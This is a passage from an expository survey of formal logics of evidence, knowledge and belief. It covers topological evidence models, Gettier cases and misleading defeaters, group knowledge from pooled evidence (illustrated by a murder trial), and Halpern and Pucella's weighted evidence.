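Belief depends only on the agent's evidence and is the same at every world, while knowledge also depends on which world is actual. Baltag and colleagues define defeasible knowledge as belief with a true justification, meaning one that contains the actual world. They reserve certainty for what is true throughout the hypothesis space, which is how the earlier models defined knowledge. Each of the four attitudes implies the weaker ones. The last column of the table uses the robot's three worlds, u (unlocked), n (locked, nobody around) and k (locked, porter with a key), to show that none of these implications can be reversed.

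| Attitude to P | Condition | A case without the next stronger attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | P is true at every world | – |
| Defeasible knowledge | a justification for P contains the actual world | evidence {u}, door unlocked: the robot knows this but is not certain |
| Justified belief | there is a justification for P | evidence {u}, door locked: the robot falsely believes it is unlocked |
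| Evidence | some combined evidence lies inside P | evidence {u} and {n, k}: the robot has evidence that the door is unlocked, but no belief |

Even a true, justified belief can fall short of knowledge, as the philosopher Edmund Gettier argued in 1963. Suppose the robot's evidence is {k}, "the porter is there with a key", and {n, k}, "the door is locked". In fact the porter is away and the door is unlocked. The robot correctly believes that it can deliver, but every justification it has for this belief relies on the porter being there with a key. None of these justifications is true at the actual world, so the robot doesn't know that it can deliver.

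Sometimes a true belief is not knowledge even though the agent has evidence of any desired precision. In an example from Baltag and colleagues, the worlds are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the evidence consists of all open intervals in that range. The agent believes that the actual number is not one of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because any interval contains a smaller interval that avoids them all. If the actual number is 0, this belief is true. But every interval that includes 0 also includes some of these fractions, so no true evidence supports the belief, and it is not knowledge.

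An agent knows P exactly when it believes P and has some true evidence for P. The true evidence may contradict other evidence and so not be a justification by itself, but its union with any justification for P is a true justification for P. So if the parcel actually left from the north by road and arrives today, the robot knows that the parcel will arrive today. It doesn't know, or even believe, that the parcel came from the north.

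This makes knowledge more demanding than in Michael Clark's 1963 proposal. Clark tried to answer Gettier by requiring that the grounds for a belief contain no falsehood, which in these models means having a true argument. If the door is unlocked and the robot has the evidence {u} and {n, k}, it has a true argument that the door is unlocked, but it doesn't know this, because the contrary message prevents the argument from being a justification.

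### How true evidence can defeat knowledge

Defeasible knowledge can be lost when an agent learns something true, unlike the safe beliefs of plausibility models, which survive learning any truth about the facts. Baltag and colleagues illustrate this with a story from the philosopher Peter Klein. Loretta carefully and correctly works out that she owes $500 in tax, then asks her accountant to check. He finds no errors, but in his letter he accidentally leaves out the word "no" and writes "Your return contains errors". Before learning what the letter says, Loretta seems to know that she owes $500, but learning it would make her stop believing this.

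The model has three worlds:

- a: she owes $500, and the accountant's letter contains a slip.
- b: she owes $500, and the accountant makes no slips.
- c: she owes a different amount, and the accountant makes no slips.

The actual world is a. Loretta's calculation gives her the evidence {a, b}, and her trust in her accountant's letters gives her {b, c}. This trust may be only a default assumption, since Baltag and colleagues also count defaults and biases as evidence. The set {a, b} overlaps all her other evidence and is true at a, so she knows that she owes $500.

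The letter's actual wording adds the evidence {a, c}, because either the accountant made a mistake or her own figure is wrong. This evidence is true, but combined with her trust in the accountant it gives {c}, which contradicts her calculation. She therefore loses her justification, and with it her belief and knowledge.

Klein proposes ignoring misleading defeaters. Baltag and colleagues define a proposition as misleading at the actual world if adding it to the agent's evidence produces new combined evidence that is false there. The letter is misleading because adding it produces the new combined evidence {c}, which is false at the actual world. They prove that an agent knows P if and only if it has an argument for P that it would still believe after adding any non-misleading proposition to its evidence. Equivalently, it has an argument for P that is consistent with every non-misleading proposition.

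One direction of the second equivalence has a short proof. Suppose an argument U for P is consistent with every non-misleading proposition. The agent's existing evidence is never misleading, because adding it again produces nothing new. So U overlaps all the evidence and is a justification. The complete description of the actual world, {x}, isn't misleading either, because intersecting it with any evidence gives either {x} or the empty set. So U contains x and is a true justification, which is what knowledge requires.

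Knowledge requires that the argument itself, and not only the belief, survive the addition of any non-misleading proposition. Whatever non-misleading proposition we add, the robot that expects to find the porter still believes that it can deliver, as Baltag and colleagues show for an abstract model of the same form. If we add {u}, the true message that the door is unlocked, {k} is no longer a justification, but {u, k} becomes an argument for the same belief. The robot therefore did not yet know that it could deliver before the message arrived, because the justification it had then would not survive the message.

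A true message can be misleading even when no words are missing from it. In the earlier example, the parcel left from the north by road. If the robot receives the true message "by road", it combines this with the false southern report about arrival times and gets new evidence that the parcel will be late. It then loses its knowledge that the parcel will arrive today. The message is misleading only because the robot already has the false report. If all of an agent's evidence is true, no truth is misleading, and the agent keeps its knowledge whenever it receives more true evidence. An agent usually can't tell whether all its evidence is true.

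### Believing that one knows

Plausibility models with S5 knowledge had to give up the principle that whoever believes something also believes that they know it. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker keeps this principle, known as full belief, and gives up negative introspection for knowledge instead. His axioms of 2006 make knowledge true and positively introspective (the logic S4) and make beliefs consistent. An agent also believes whatever it knows, and knows what it believes and what it doesn't believe. Full belief is the remaining axiom:

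Bφ → BKφ.

From these axioms Stalnaker proves that belief is definable from knowledge:

Bφ ↔ ¬K¬Kφ.

That is, an agent believes φ exactly when, for all it knows, it knows φ. From left to right, suppose the agent believes φ. Then it believes that it knows φ. Since its beliefs are consistent, it doesn't believe that it doesn't know φ, so it doesn't know that it doesn't know φ. From right to left, suppose the agent doesn't believe φ. Then it knows that it doesn't believe φ. Since knowledge requires belief, it also knows that it doesn't know φ.

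Topological models satisfy all of Stalnaker's axioms. If the agent believes P, the largest argument for P, called the interior of P, is dense. The agent then knows P at exactly the worlds in this interior. Since the interior is both open and dense, it also justifies the belief that the agent knows P. Negative introspection fails whenever a belief is false. If the robot wrongly believes that the door is unlocked, it doesn't know that the door is unlocked, but it believes that it does. The 2022 definitions satisfy Stalnaker's axioms for all topologies, while earlier topological models by the same group satisfied them only for an unusual class.

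One objection is that people often believe things without thinking they know them. Bjorndahl and Özgün (2016), in *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, give the example "I believe Mary is in her office, but I'm not sure". The reply is that Stalnaker means a stronger attitude, subjective certainty, and someone who feels certain of something can't distinguish this from knowing it. This defends the principle but fits topological models less well, because belief in those models can be so fragile that it is hard to call it certainty. A single hurried message from a courier, if nothing contradicts it, is enough to make the robot believe that it knows the door is unlocked, and a single contrary message is enough to remove that belief.

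Bjorndahl and Özgün's main objection is that "full belief" and "knowledge implies belief" are plausible only on different readings of knowledge. Suppose knowing something means having available evidence that entails it. If "available" means in hand, an agent should believe whatever it knows, but full belief is implausible because the agent can be certain of φ without being certain that it already has evidence that entails φ. If "available" includes evidence the agent could go out and find, full belief becomes reasonable, since an agent should be certain of something only if it thinks it could come to know it. But then knowledge no longer implies belief, because nobody believes everything they could find out.

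Baltag and colleagues' definition offers a way to resist this objection. It requires only a justification that happens to be true, not evidence that guarantees φ, and both principles hold for that single notion of knowledge. The objection does hold for certainty, since a robot whose only evidence is {u} believes that the door is unlocked but doesn't believe that it is certain of this.

### What the agent could come to know

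Bjorndahl and Özgün represent the two kinds of availability separately. They evaluate statements at a pair (x, U), where x is the actual world and U is the evidence the agent has in hand. U always contains x, so this evidence is true. The open sets now represent evidence that the agent could obtain, which it need not have yet. There are two operators:

- Kφ, "the agent knows φ", is true at (x, U) if φ is true throughout U.
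- □φ, "φ is knowable", is true at (x, U) if some open set contains x and lies inside the part of U where φ is true.

In their example, you measure your height as 5 feet 10 inches, give or take an inch. You know that you are under 6 feet. If your height is really 5 feet 10½ inches, you don't know that you are taller than 5 feet 10, but a finer measurement could establish it. If you are exactly 5 feet 10, you are not taller than 5 feet 10, but no measurement with a margin of error can show this. (As with conditional belief, the reading of □ needs care when φ is about the agent's own ignorance.)

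In place of full belief they propose responsible belief, Bφ → B□φ: an agent that believes φ also believes that φ is knowable. This principle does not make belief definable from the other two notions. For that they need two further principles. Weak factivity requires a believed statement to be compatible with all the true evidence the agent could obtain. Confident belief requires the agent to be sure that it is not in a borderline case, like that of someone who is exactly 5 feet 10. With these additions,

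Bφ ↔ K◇□φ,

where ◇ means "no obtainable true evidence refutes that". The agent believes φ if it knows that, whatever it measures, some further measurement could still establish φ.

Mathematically, this is almost the same condition as in Baltag and colleagues' models, except that density is now relative to U. But the open sets have a different meaning, which changes what the agent can believe. Suppose a door is locked, the courier wrongly tells the robot it is unlocked, and the robot could check by looking. In Baltag and colleagues' models, the robot can believe the courier because it hasn't looked yet and has no evidence that the door is locked. Weak factivity rules out this belief because obtainable evidence would refute it. In a model where observation could single out every world, the agent believes only what it already knows.

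Bjorndahl and Özgün therefore also study weaker logics without one or both of the additional principles. In the basic version, the agent has a conjecture V, an open set inside U, and believes whatever is true throughout V. The actual world need not belong to V, so the robot can adopt "unlocked" as its conjecture and be wrong about something it could have checked. However, the evidence in hand doesn't determine the conjecture, which is specified as part of the model, much like the ranking in plausibility models.

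### Different rules for arguments and negation

Requiring a justification to be consistent with all the evidence is strict, because every piece of evidence counts equally against it. *Argument-based Belief in Topological Structures* (Shi, Smets and Velázquez-Quesada, 2017) lets one argument attack another without being attacked in return. The agent first accepts the arguments that have no attackers. It then repeatedly accepts any argument whose attackers are all attacked by arguments it has already accepted, until no more qualify. The agent believes whatever an accepted argument supports.

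In their example, Tom asks his colleagues about a new animal at the zoo. Some tell him it is a penguin, some a pterosaur and some a bat. Two colleagues he really trusts tell him that it can fly and that it is not a mammal. "It can fly" attacks "penguin", and "it is not a mammal" attacks "bat", but neither "penguin" nor "bat" attacks back. Tom therefore accepts both trusted claims. Together they imply that the animal is a pterosaur, but "penguin or bat" attacks that conclusion, and only "pterosaur" itself attacks back. So Tom believes that the animal can fly and is not a mammal, but doesn't believe that it is a pterosaur.

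His beliefs are no longer closed under conjunction, although he can combine his evidence. Shi and colleagues argue that this doesn't make him irrational, because combining evidence and deciding what to believe are different tasks. In the topological model with the same evidence, the three specific answers rule out every justification except the set of all worlds, so Tom believes nothing more specific than "penguin, pterosaur or bat". If we instead gave the two trusted claims priority under the lexicographic rule, he would believe that the animal is a pterosaur, so the evidence alone doesn't determine what he should believe.

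The choice of logic affects which attitudes the formal language can express. Classical topological models idealise agents as logically omniscient. In *Non-classical Topological Evidence Logic*, Sedlár (2026) asks whether their notion of justification also depends on classical logic. P has a justification when no evidence lies wholly outside P's interior, and the classical formula for this uses negation to express "outside". Intuitionistic logic drops the principle that every statement is either true or false, which makes negation more demanding. But the same evidence excludes a statement as before, so the classical formula still expresses justification. The formula fails in relevant logic, where a contradiction does not imply everything, so Sedlár has to add an operator for evidence that lies outside a proposition in order to express justification.

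## Several agents: separate relations for what is ruled out and what is supported

In the topological models of the last section, the agent has the same evidence, and therefore the same beliefs, at every world. This becomes a problem only when there is a second agent. If a robot believes at some world that the door is locked, it believes this at every world, so a second robot that shares those worlds is certain that the first believes it, without ever having heard from the first. Dos Santos Gomes (2025) points out in *Virtual Group Knowledge on Topological Evidence Models* that every belief of either agent becomes common knowledge, meaning that both know of it, both know that both know, and so on. Ramírez Abarca (2015) solved this in *Topological Models for Group Knowledge and Belief* by giving each agent a partition of the worlds, so that an agent's beliefs can differ from one class of the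 partition to another.

Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes (2025), in *Virtual Group Knowledge and Group Belief in Topological Evidence Models (Extended Version)*, use such partitions to study what a group could know if its members pooled their evidence. In a large class of their models, two relations are enough to describe each agent. A **relational evidence model** consists of a set of worlds, a valuation and, for each agent i:

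- an equivalence relation ∼ᵢ, where x ∼ᵢ y means that i cannot tell x and y apart;
- a preorder ≤ᵢ, where x ≤ᵢ y means that all of i's evidence that holds at x also holds at y.

The relations must satisfy one condition: if x ≤ᵢ y, then x ∼ᵢ y.

The ∼ᵢ-class of the actual world is the agent's hypothesis space, which contains exactly the worlds that the agent's hard evidence allows. The preorder ≤ᵢ orders those worlds by how well the agent's evidence supports them. The evidence leaves undecided whatever differs between the best-supported worlds in the class.

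The condition means that evidence ranks only worlds the agent cannot tell apart. Take worlds u (unlocked), n (locked, nobody around) and k (locked, porter with a key). One robot is at the end of the corridor and has ruled out nothing, so all three worlds form a single class. A second robot is at the door and can see whether it is locked, so its classes are {u} and {n, k}. Both robots receive the message that delivery is possible, {u, k}. For the corridor robot, u and k are tied above n. For the door robot, k is above n, but u is not comparable with either because the robot can already tell it apart from both.

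Suppose n is the actual world. The corridor robot falsely believes that it can deliver. The door robot is certain that the door is locked and falsely believes that the porter is there. At u, the door robot would instead be certain that the door is unlocked. The corridor robot is therefore certain that the door robot knows whether the door is locked, although it has no belief of its own about the lock.

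In topological terms, the condition requires each class of the partition to be an open set, so that hard evidence also counts as evidence. This involves no loss of generality. *Topological Evidence Logics* (Baltag, Bezhanishvili and Fernández González, 2022) shows that if a partition does not meet the requirement, we can restrict every piece of evidence to each class and obtain a model that does, without changing what the agents know.

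### Four attitudes from two relations

The table gives the four attitudes and their truth conditions at a world x. The formula ◇ᵢφ means that φ is true at some world at least as well supported as x.

| Attitude | Formula | Condition at x |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | [∀]ᵢφ | φ is true at every y with x ∼ᵢ y |
| Factive evidence | □ᵢφ | φ is true at every y with x ≤ᵢ y |
| Belief | Bᵢφ = [∀]ᵢ◇ᵢ□ᵢφ | from every world in x's class, we can move to one at least as well supported, above which φ is always true |
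| Defeasible knowledge | Kᵢφ = □ᵢφ ∧ Bᵢφ | i believes φ and has factive evidence for it |

"Factive" means true, so □ᵢ covers only evidence that holds at the actual world. Van Benthem and Pacuit's corresponding operator also covers false evidence. In a finite model, the agent believes φ if φ is true at every maximal world in its class. For the agent to know φ, φ must also be true at every world at least as well supported as the actual one.

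If ≤ᵢ compares all the worlds in each class, the finite models are plausibility models, and □ᵢ is safe belief. Every maximal world is then at least as well supported as the actual one, so factive evidence for φ guarantees belief in φ. Safe belief and knowledge therefore coincide in these models. They can differ only when the evidence leaves some worlds in a class unranked relative to each other.

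Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes prove that relational evidence models correspond to the Alexandroff topological models, in which the intersection of any number of open sets is open. We get the ordering from the topology by putting x ≤ᵢ y if x and y are in the same class and every open set that contains x also contains y. We get the topology back by taking, for each world x, the set of worlds at least as well supported as x as the strongest true evidence at x. The translation keeps the same worlds and preserves the truth of every statement about certainty, evidence, belief and knowledge.

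All finite topologies are Alexandroff, and so are some infinite ones. In the depot example, with a message "at least n parcels" for every n, the totals are in their usual numerical order. No total is maximal, but the formula for belief still gives the same beliefs as the topological definition.

The correspondence fails for the agent whose evidence consists of all open intervals between 0 and 1. For any two numbers, each lies in an interval that excludes the other, so the ordering ranks neither above the other. An agent described only by this ordering would believe only what is true of every number. The agent in the topological model believes much more, for instance that the number is not one of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

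### Pooling the evidence of a group

For a group G, we pool the members' evidence by intersecting their relations:

- x ∼ᴳ y if and only if x ∼ᵢ y for every i in G;
- x ≤ᴳ y if and only if x ≤ᵢ y for every i in G.

The group rules out every world that at least one member has ruled out. It ranks y at least as high as x only if every member does. This is the intersection rule of Baltag and Occhipinti Liberman, with agents in place of sources. Group certainty, evidence, belief and knowledge keep the same definitions as before, with ∼ᴳ and ≤ᴳ replacing an individual's relations. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes call the resulting knowledge "virtual" because the members may not have pooled anything yet.

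A group can know more than its members. If one robot has the message "delivery is possible" and another has "the door is locked", neither believes that the porter is there. The two messages together support this conclusion, just as they did for a single robot, so the group knows that the porter is there if k is the actual world.

It can also know less. If some members' evidence is false, pooling can destroy knowledge that every member had.

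### The murder trial

Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes illustrate this with a murder trial. Charles, a lawyer, is accused of killing his wife Daisy. Alice is the jury foreperson and Bob is the detective. The evidence concerns whether Charles was caught in the act and whether he intended to kill. In the story, either is enough to make him guilty.

Alice has heard two witnesses in court. A colleague testified that a week after insuring Daisy, and days before she died, Charles had asked about collecting life insurance after a sudden death. This supports intent, {w₂, w₄}. Charles's friend Ed testified that he and Charles were watching television at the time, which supports the claim that Charles was not caught in the act, {w₃, w₄}.

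Bob has two items that the court refused to admit. A man who was drunk at the time identified Charles as the killer ({w₁, w₂}). Charles handed over ten years of love letters addressed to Daisy as evidence that he had no intent ({w₁, w₃}).

In fact Charles killed Daisy and meant to, so w₂ is the actual world. Ed lied, and the letters were only a week old.

| World | Caught in the act | Intent | Guilty | Alice's evidence that holds | Bob's evidence that holds |
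|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | no | yes | none | eyewitness, letters |
| w₂ (actual) | yes | yes | yes | colleague | eyewitness |
| w₃ | no | no | no | alibi | letters |
| w₄ | no | yes | yes | colleague, alibi | none |

Neither Alice nor Bob has ruled out any of the four worlds, so each has a single class. In Alice's ordering, found by comparing the entries in her column, w₄ is at the top, w₁ is at the bottom, and w₂ and w₃ are between them, unranked relative to each other. Bob's ordering is the reverse, with w₁ at the top and w₄ at the bottom.

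Alice therefore believes that Charles intended to kill but was not caught in the act. Bob believes that Charles was caught in the act but did not intend to kill. They disagree on both questions, but each believes that Charles is guilty.

Alice and Bob also both know that Charles is guilty. The worlds at least as well supported as w₂ are w₂ and w₄ for Alice, and w₂ and w₁ for Bob. Charles is guilty at all of these worlds, so each of them has factive evidence of his guilt as well as believing it.

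When we pool their evidence, one world ranks at least as high as another only if both orderings rank it that way. The orderings are exact opposites, so no two different worlds are ranked against each other, and all four are maximal. The group believes only what is true at all four, and Charles is innocent at w₃, so the group does not believe that he is guilty. It still has factive evidence of his guilt, but it also has combined evidence of his innocence, because the alibi and the letters together single out w₃.

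The letters alone are enough to undermine Alice's belief. If Bob told her only about the eyewitness, her maximal worlds would be w₂ and w₄, and she would still know that Charles is guilty. If he told her only about the letters, her maximal worlds would be w₃ and w₄. She would lose the belief, and hearing about the eyewitness afterwards would not restore it. Ed's alibi alone is likewise enough to undermine Bob's belief.

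The example treats all four items as equally reliable, although the court excluded Bob's evidence partly because it was less reliable. If we give the two court testimonies priority under the lexicographic rule, then w₄ is the only maximal world, only w₂ and w₄ rank at least as high as w₂, and the group knows that Charles is guilty. Priorities would not help if the sources were equally reliable, or if we misjudged which to trust.

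The model also oversimplifies the story. Since neither agent has ruled anything out, Bob has the same beliefs at every world that Alice considers possible. She is therefore certain that he thinks Charles is guilty, although she has no access to his evidence. She even believes that he doesn't know it, because at w₄, the world she favours, all his evidence is false. We can fix this by adding worlds where Bob has different evidence and worlds where Alice does. Each of them still knows that Charles is guilty, and pooling their evidence at the actual world still leaves the same four possibilities unranked, so the loss of knowledge does not depend on leaving those worlds out.

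### Should a group know whatever its members know?

The trial violates group monotonicity, the principle that whatever a group knows, every larger group containing it also knows. The principle comes from the study of distributed knowledge, which Halpern and Moses introduced for systems of communicating processors. In the standard example, Alice knows p and Bob knows that p implies q, so they have distributed knowledge of q, even if neither knows it alone. When knowledge means certainty, the group's accessibility relation is the intersection of its members' relations. Monotonicity then holds automatically, because adding members can rule out more worlds but never restore any.

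Dos Santos Gomes separates two readings of distributed knowledge: what a fictitious wise man would know if he knew exactly what each group member knows, and what the members could come to know by communicating. The two readings nearly always agree for certainty, but not for defeasible knowledge. The dispute over monotonicity is largely about which reading a definition should capture.

Ramírez Abarca keeps monotonicity by making individual knowledge more demanding. As dos Santos Gomes explains, Ramírez Abarca still evaluates the group's knowledge on the pooled evidence, but individual knowledge now also depends on a topology of evidence that could be learned in the future. This topology includes both agents' current evidence. In the trial, pooling does not give the group knowledge of Charles's guilt, so if the group must know whatever its members know, neither Alice nor Bob knew he was guilty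 before they pooled their evidence.

This verdict has some appeal, since we might hesitate to say that Alice knows something when a police file contains evidence that would change her mind. But it makes knowledge hard to keep, because Charles could deprive Alice of hers by forging letters she never sees.

Fernández González (2018), in *Generic Models for Topological Evidence Logics*, leaves individual knowledge alone and changes the group's. The later paper, *Topological Evidence Logics*, defends his definition by appeal to the wise man. On this view, pooling all the evidence describes the group's implicit evidence, and its implicit knowledge should depend only on what the members actually know, which keeps misleading evidence out. For two agents, the definition is:

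Dφ ("φ is distributed knowledge") is true at x if and only if there are sets U₁ and U₂ such that U₁ is a justification for agent 1 at x, U₂ is a justification for agent 2 at x, x belongs to both sets, and φ is true throughout U₁ ∩ U₂.

For Kᴳ, we pool the agents' evidence before looking for justifications, whereas for D, each agent finds its own justifications and we then combine the true ones. Monotonicity follows for D because, if the first agent knows φ, we can take its justification as U₁ and the whole set of worlds as U₂.

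In the trial, Alice knows that Charles intended to kill, and Bob knows that he was caught in the act. Combining the two gives {w₂}, so according to D the group knows everything about the case. But at w₃, where Charles is innocent, the alibi and the letters are both true. Alice then knows that he was not caught in the act and Bob knows that he had no intent, so the group has distributed knowledge of his innocence even though both of them believe he is guilty. The same calculation works at w₁ and w₄, so the group "knows" the whole truth whatever happened, even though its four pieces of evidence are the same in every case.

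A wise man could reach these conclusions only if somebody told him which of the members' beliefs were knowledge. Alice and Bob can't tell him. Alice believes both that Charles had intent and that he was not caught in the act. By the principle of full belief, she also believes that she knows both. At w₂ she knows only the first, but she can't tell which of the two beliefs is knowledge.

Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes's main argument against D is that fallible agents can't share exactly what they know. Agents with certain knowledge can, because they can tell what they know. Fallible agents have to share all their beliefs or all their evidence, and then form new beliefs from the result. New evidence can defeat what an agent knew before, so Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes conclude that any realistic notion of fallible group knowledge must violate monotonicity.

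To make the argument precise, they define an operation of **evidence sharing**. When a group G shares its evidence, every member's relations ∼ᵢ and ≤ᵢ become ∼ᴳ and ≤ᴳ. Outsiders keep their own relations, and the worlds and the valuation stay the same. Everybody knows that the sharing takes place, but only the members learn what the others have. For every proposition P and every member i, they prove that:

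i knows P after the sharing if and only if G virtually knows P before it.

The same holds for certainty, factive evidence and belief. Here P is a fixed set of worlds, so the result applies directly to facts such as Charles's guilt. For a statement about the agents' own attitudes, we also have to allow for the effect of sharing on the statement itself, as with conditional belief. If A is the group of all agents, the general law is:

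[share A]Kᵢφ ↔ Kᴬ[share A]φ,

where [share A] reads "after everybody has shared all their evidence". Agent i will know φ exactly when the group virtually knows, before sharing, that φ will be true afterwards.

The theorem gives only limited support to this notion of group knowledge, because it holds almost by construction. Group knowledge is defined as individual knowledge on the pooled relations, and sharing gives each member those relations. The argument for the definition therefore depends mainly on the claim that sharing all the evidence is the right model of what a group can achieve.

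That claim is reasonable, but a group can communicate in other ways. Suppose Alice and Bob exchange only their final accounts, {w₄} and {w₁}, and treat these as their whole evidence. The accounts contradict each other, but Charles is guilty in both, so Alice and Bob still believe he is guilty. They no longer know it, because their belief rests only on two false accounts. If they share all their evidence, they lose the belief as well as the knowledge, but they can then examine that evidence further, for instance by having the letters tested.

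The conclusion that every realistic notion must violate monotonicity is also too strong as stated, because Ramírez Abarca's notion of knowledge is monotonic and is defined on pooled evidence. His approach is unattractive only if we think that what Alice knows should depend on her own evidence and the facts, and not on evidence held by others. Given that assumption, the trial is a counterexample to monotonicity for any group that pools everything and treats its sources alike. D instead describes what an observer could work out if they could already tell the true justifications from the false ones. For agents that must reach conclusions by exchanging evidence, the non-monotonic notion is more useful.

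Monotonicity holds when all the members' evidence is true, because an agent with only true evidence keeps its knowledge when it receives more true evidence. So if a member loses knowledge when the group pools its evidence, at least one member must have false evidence.

### Axioms and an open question

Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes give complete axiom systems, meaning that every statement true in all the models is provable. In the logic of group evidence, certainty obeys S5 and factive evidence obeys S4. If a group is certain of something, it also has factive evidence for it. Both attitudes are monotonic, because a group has all the evidence of any smaller group within it.

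Their logic of knowledge and belief covers each individual and the group A of all agents. It applies Stalnaker's axioms to both and adds three principles in place of monotonicity:

- **Super-introspection:** Bᵢφ → KᴬBᵢφ. The group virtually knows what its members believe.
- **Weak monotonicity:** (Kᵢφ ∧ Bᴬφ) → Kᴬφ. If a member knows φ and the group believes φ, then the group knows φ.
- **Consistency with distributed knowledge:** if each member i knows some φᵢ, the group does not believe that the φᵢ are not all true.

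Weak monotonicity holds because a member who knows φ has true evidence for it, and pooling never removes this evidence. The group then needs only to believe φ in order to know it, and the axiom assumes that belief. In the trial, the group does not believe φ.

The third principle limits how far pooling evidence can undermine knowledge. Suppose each member knows some φᵢ. Their true evidence combines into a set of worlds that contains the actual world and in which every φᵢ is true. A justification for believing that at least one φᵢ is false would have to overlap this set, which is impossible because every φᵢ is true throughout it. So if even one member knows φ, the group never believes that φ is false. Sharing evidence can take Alice from knowing that Charles is guilty to having no opinion, but it cannot make her believe that he is innocent.

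Both logics are decidable, so an algorithm can determine whether any given statement is true in all the models. They remain decidable when the sharing operation is added, because laws like the one above let us rewrite every statement about sharing as a statement without it.

The completeness proofs start from looser structures in which each group has its own relations. These are contained in the relations of each member but may be smaller than their intersection. The proofs then unfold such a structure into a tree where the group's relations are exactly the intersection. This is not enough for the logic of knowledge and belief, because its language cannot express evidence directly. Baltag, Gattinger and Gomes therefore first prove a representation theorem that recovers suitable evidence relations from the structure.

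Their method does not extend to a logic that covers the knowledge and belief of every subgroup. This limitation matters only with three or more agents, because with two the only groups are the individuals and the pair. With three, we may want to reason about what Alice and Bob would know without Carol. The three principles remain true when we replace the member with any group and the full group with any larger group that contains it. For example, (Kᴴφ ∧ Bᴳφ) → Kᴳφ holds whenever H is part of G. Nobody has shown that the generalised principles are complete.

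This logic is also decidable, because we can translate it into the logic of group evidence. We could therefore list all its valid statements mechanically and call the list an axiom system, but no short set of principles from which the rest follow appears to have been published by October 2026. Diéguez and Fernández-Duque (2026), in *Common Knowledge Always, Forever*, prove decidability for a different topological logic of several agents, which can express common knowledge. That logic builds group attitudes by combining agents' operators in sequence, by union and by repetition. Pooling evidence requires an intersection, which none of these operations provides, so their result does not settle the question.

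We can also check whether a statement holds in one given model rather than in all models. Dos Santos Gomes wrote two Haskell programs that do this for the language of group evidence. One lists the worlds explicitly. The other represents them symbolically, because the number of worlds can double with each additional yes-or-no question, and the evidence sets make the model larger still.

### One set of worlds for every agent

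All these definitions require the agents to share one set of worlds. Pooling intersects Alice's {w₂, w₄} with Bob's {w₁, w₂}, which makes sense only if w₂ is the same possibility for both.

Agents that share a set of worlds can still differ in how finely they distinguish them. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Explainable Belief Harmonization under Dynamic Epistemic Partitions*, model three sensors over six road-surface conditions. A laser scanner divides the conditions into three classes, a camera divides them into two, and an ultrasonic sensor cannot distinguish any of them. Each sensor has a probability distribution that must assign equal probabilities to conditions the sensor cannot distinguish. If a sensor gains resolution, its old distribution still meets this requirement. If it loses resolution, for example because of rain, the system averages the probabilities within each merged class.

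But this treats a sensor that lacks a distinction as if it had the distinction but was uncertain about the answer. The ultrasonic sensor only detects obstacles, yet its hypothesis space in the model contains six surface conditions, each with probability 1/6. These probabilities depend on how the designer divides the worlds. If the designer split one condition into two, its probability would rise to 2/7, although nothing about the sensor had changed.

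The same problem arises when people think about a case in different terms. Suppose Bob has considered that Charles might have hired somebody to kill Daisy, but Alice has never thought of it. If we add worlds for this possibility, Alice's relations must cover them too. We then have to decide whether her evidence holds at those worlds, and the model will describe her as having considered them. If we leave the worlds out, Bob cannot bring up the possibility, because sharing evidence in these models can change which worlds agents rule out or favour but cannot add new ones.

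Dos Santos Gomes mentions product models as a way to combine agents whose evidence concerns different sets of states. Each agent's states form one dimension of a larger space, as the horizontal and vertical positions of a point do on a plane. The agents therefore do not need to start from the same list of possibilities, but the modeller still has to construct the combined space and decide how each agent's evidence applies to it.

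## Weighted evidence: hypotheses, observations and likelihoods

When a robot gives a locksmith's report priority, no number of couriers can outweigh it. For weak reports to add up, the robot needs to know how likely each report would be if the door were locked, and how likely if it were unlocked. Halpern and Pucella (2006), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence*, build a model from such probabilities. Its basic component is an **evidence space**, which consists of:

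- a finite set H of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true;
- a finite set O of possible observations;
- for each hypothesis h, a likelihood function μₕ, where μₕ(ob) is the probability of observing ob if h is true.

H is the agent's hypothesis space. The evidence space contains no probabilities for the hypotheses themselves, because the agent's beliefs form a separate component.

The **weight** that an observation gives to a hypothesis is its likelihood under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of its likelihoods under all the hypotheses:

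w(ob, h) = μₕ(ob) / Σ μₕ′(ob), where the sum runs over every h′ in H.

Suppose Alice tosses a coin that is either fair or double-headed. The probability of heads is 1/2 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is double-headed. One head therefore gives "fair" a weight of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1) = 1/3 and "double-headed" a weight of 2/3. One tail gives "fair" a weight of 1 and "double-headed" a weight of 0, since a double-headed coin cannot land tails. A weight of 0 works like hard evidence because it rules out the hypothesis, while the weights 1/3 and 2/3 are soft evidence.

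To combine several observations, we multiply their weights for each hypothesis and then divide by the total, so that the results again add up to 1. After three heads, the products are 1/27 for "fair" and 8/27 for "double-headed", which gives weights of 1/9 and 8/9. This rule assumes that the observations are independent given each hypothesis, which means that once we know which coin Alice is using, the result of one toss doesn't change the probabilities for the next.

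### From prior to posterior belief

The weights for a given observation add up to 1, but they are not the probabilities of the hypotheses. For those we also need a prior, which is the agent's probability for each hypothesis before the observation. We combine it with the weights by the same rule: multiply for each hypothesis and divide by the total. If the prior for "double-headed" is 1 in 100, the posterior after three heads is

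(1/100 × 8/9) / (1/100 × 8/9 + 99/100 × 1/9) = 8/107, or about 7.5%.

| Heads in a row | Weight for "fair" | Weight for "double-headed" | Posterior for "double-headed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 7.5% |
| 7 | 1/129 | 128/129 | 56% |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1024/1025 | 91% |

Three heads in a row multiply the odds that the coin is double-headed rather than fair by eight. This evidence strongly favours "double-headed", but that hypothesis was so improbable beforehand that "fair" remains far more likely, and the agent still should not believe that the coin is double-headed.

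This is why Halpern and Pucella treat evidence as a function from prior to posterior beliefs, an idea that Halpern and Fagin proposed in 1992. The same three heads raise a 1% prior to 7.5% and a 50% prior to 89%. If the agent has both a prior and the likelihoods, this function gives the same posterior as Bayes' rule. If it has no prior, it can still state the weights, but they don't determine the posterior. Even a hundred heads are compatible with any posterior strictly between 0 and 1, because a small enough prior could offset them.

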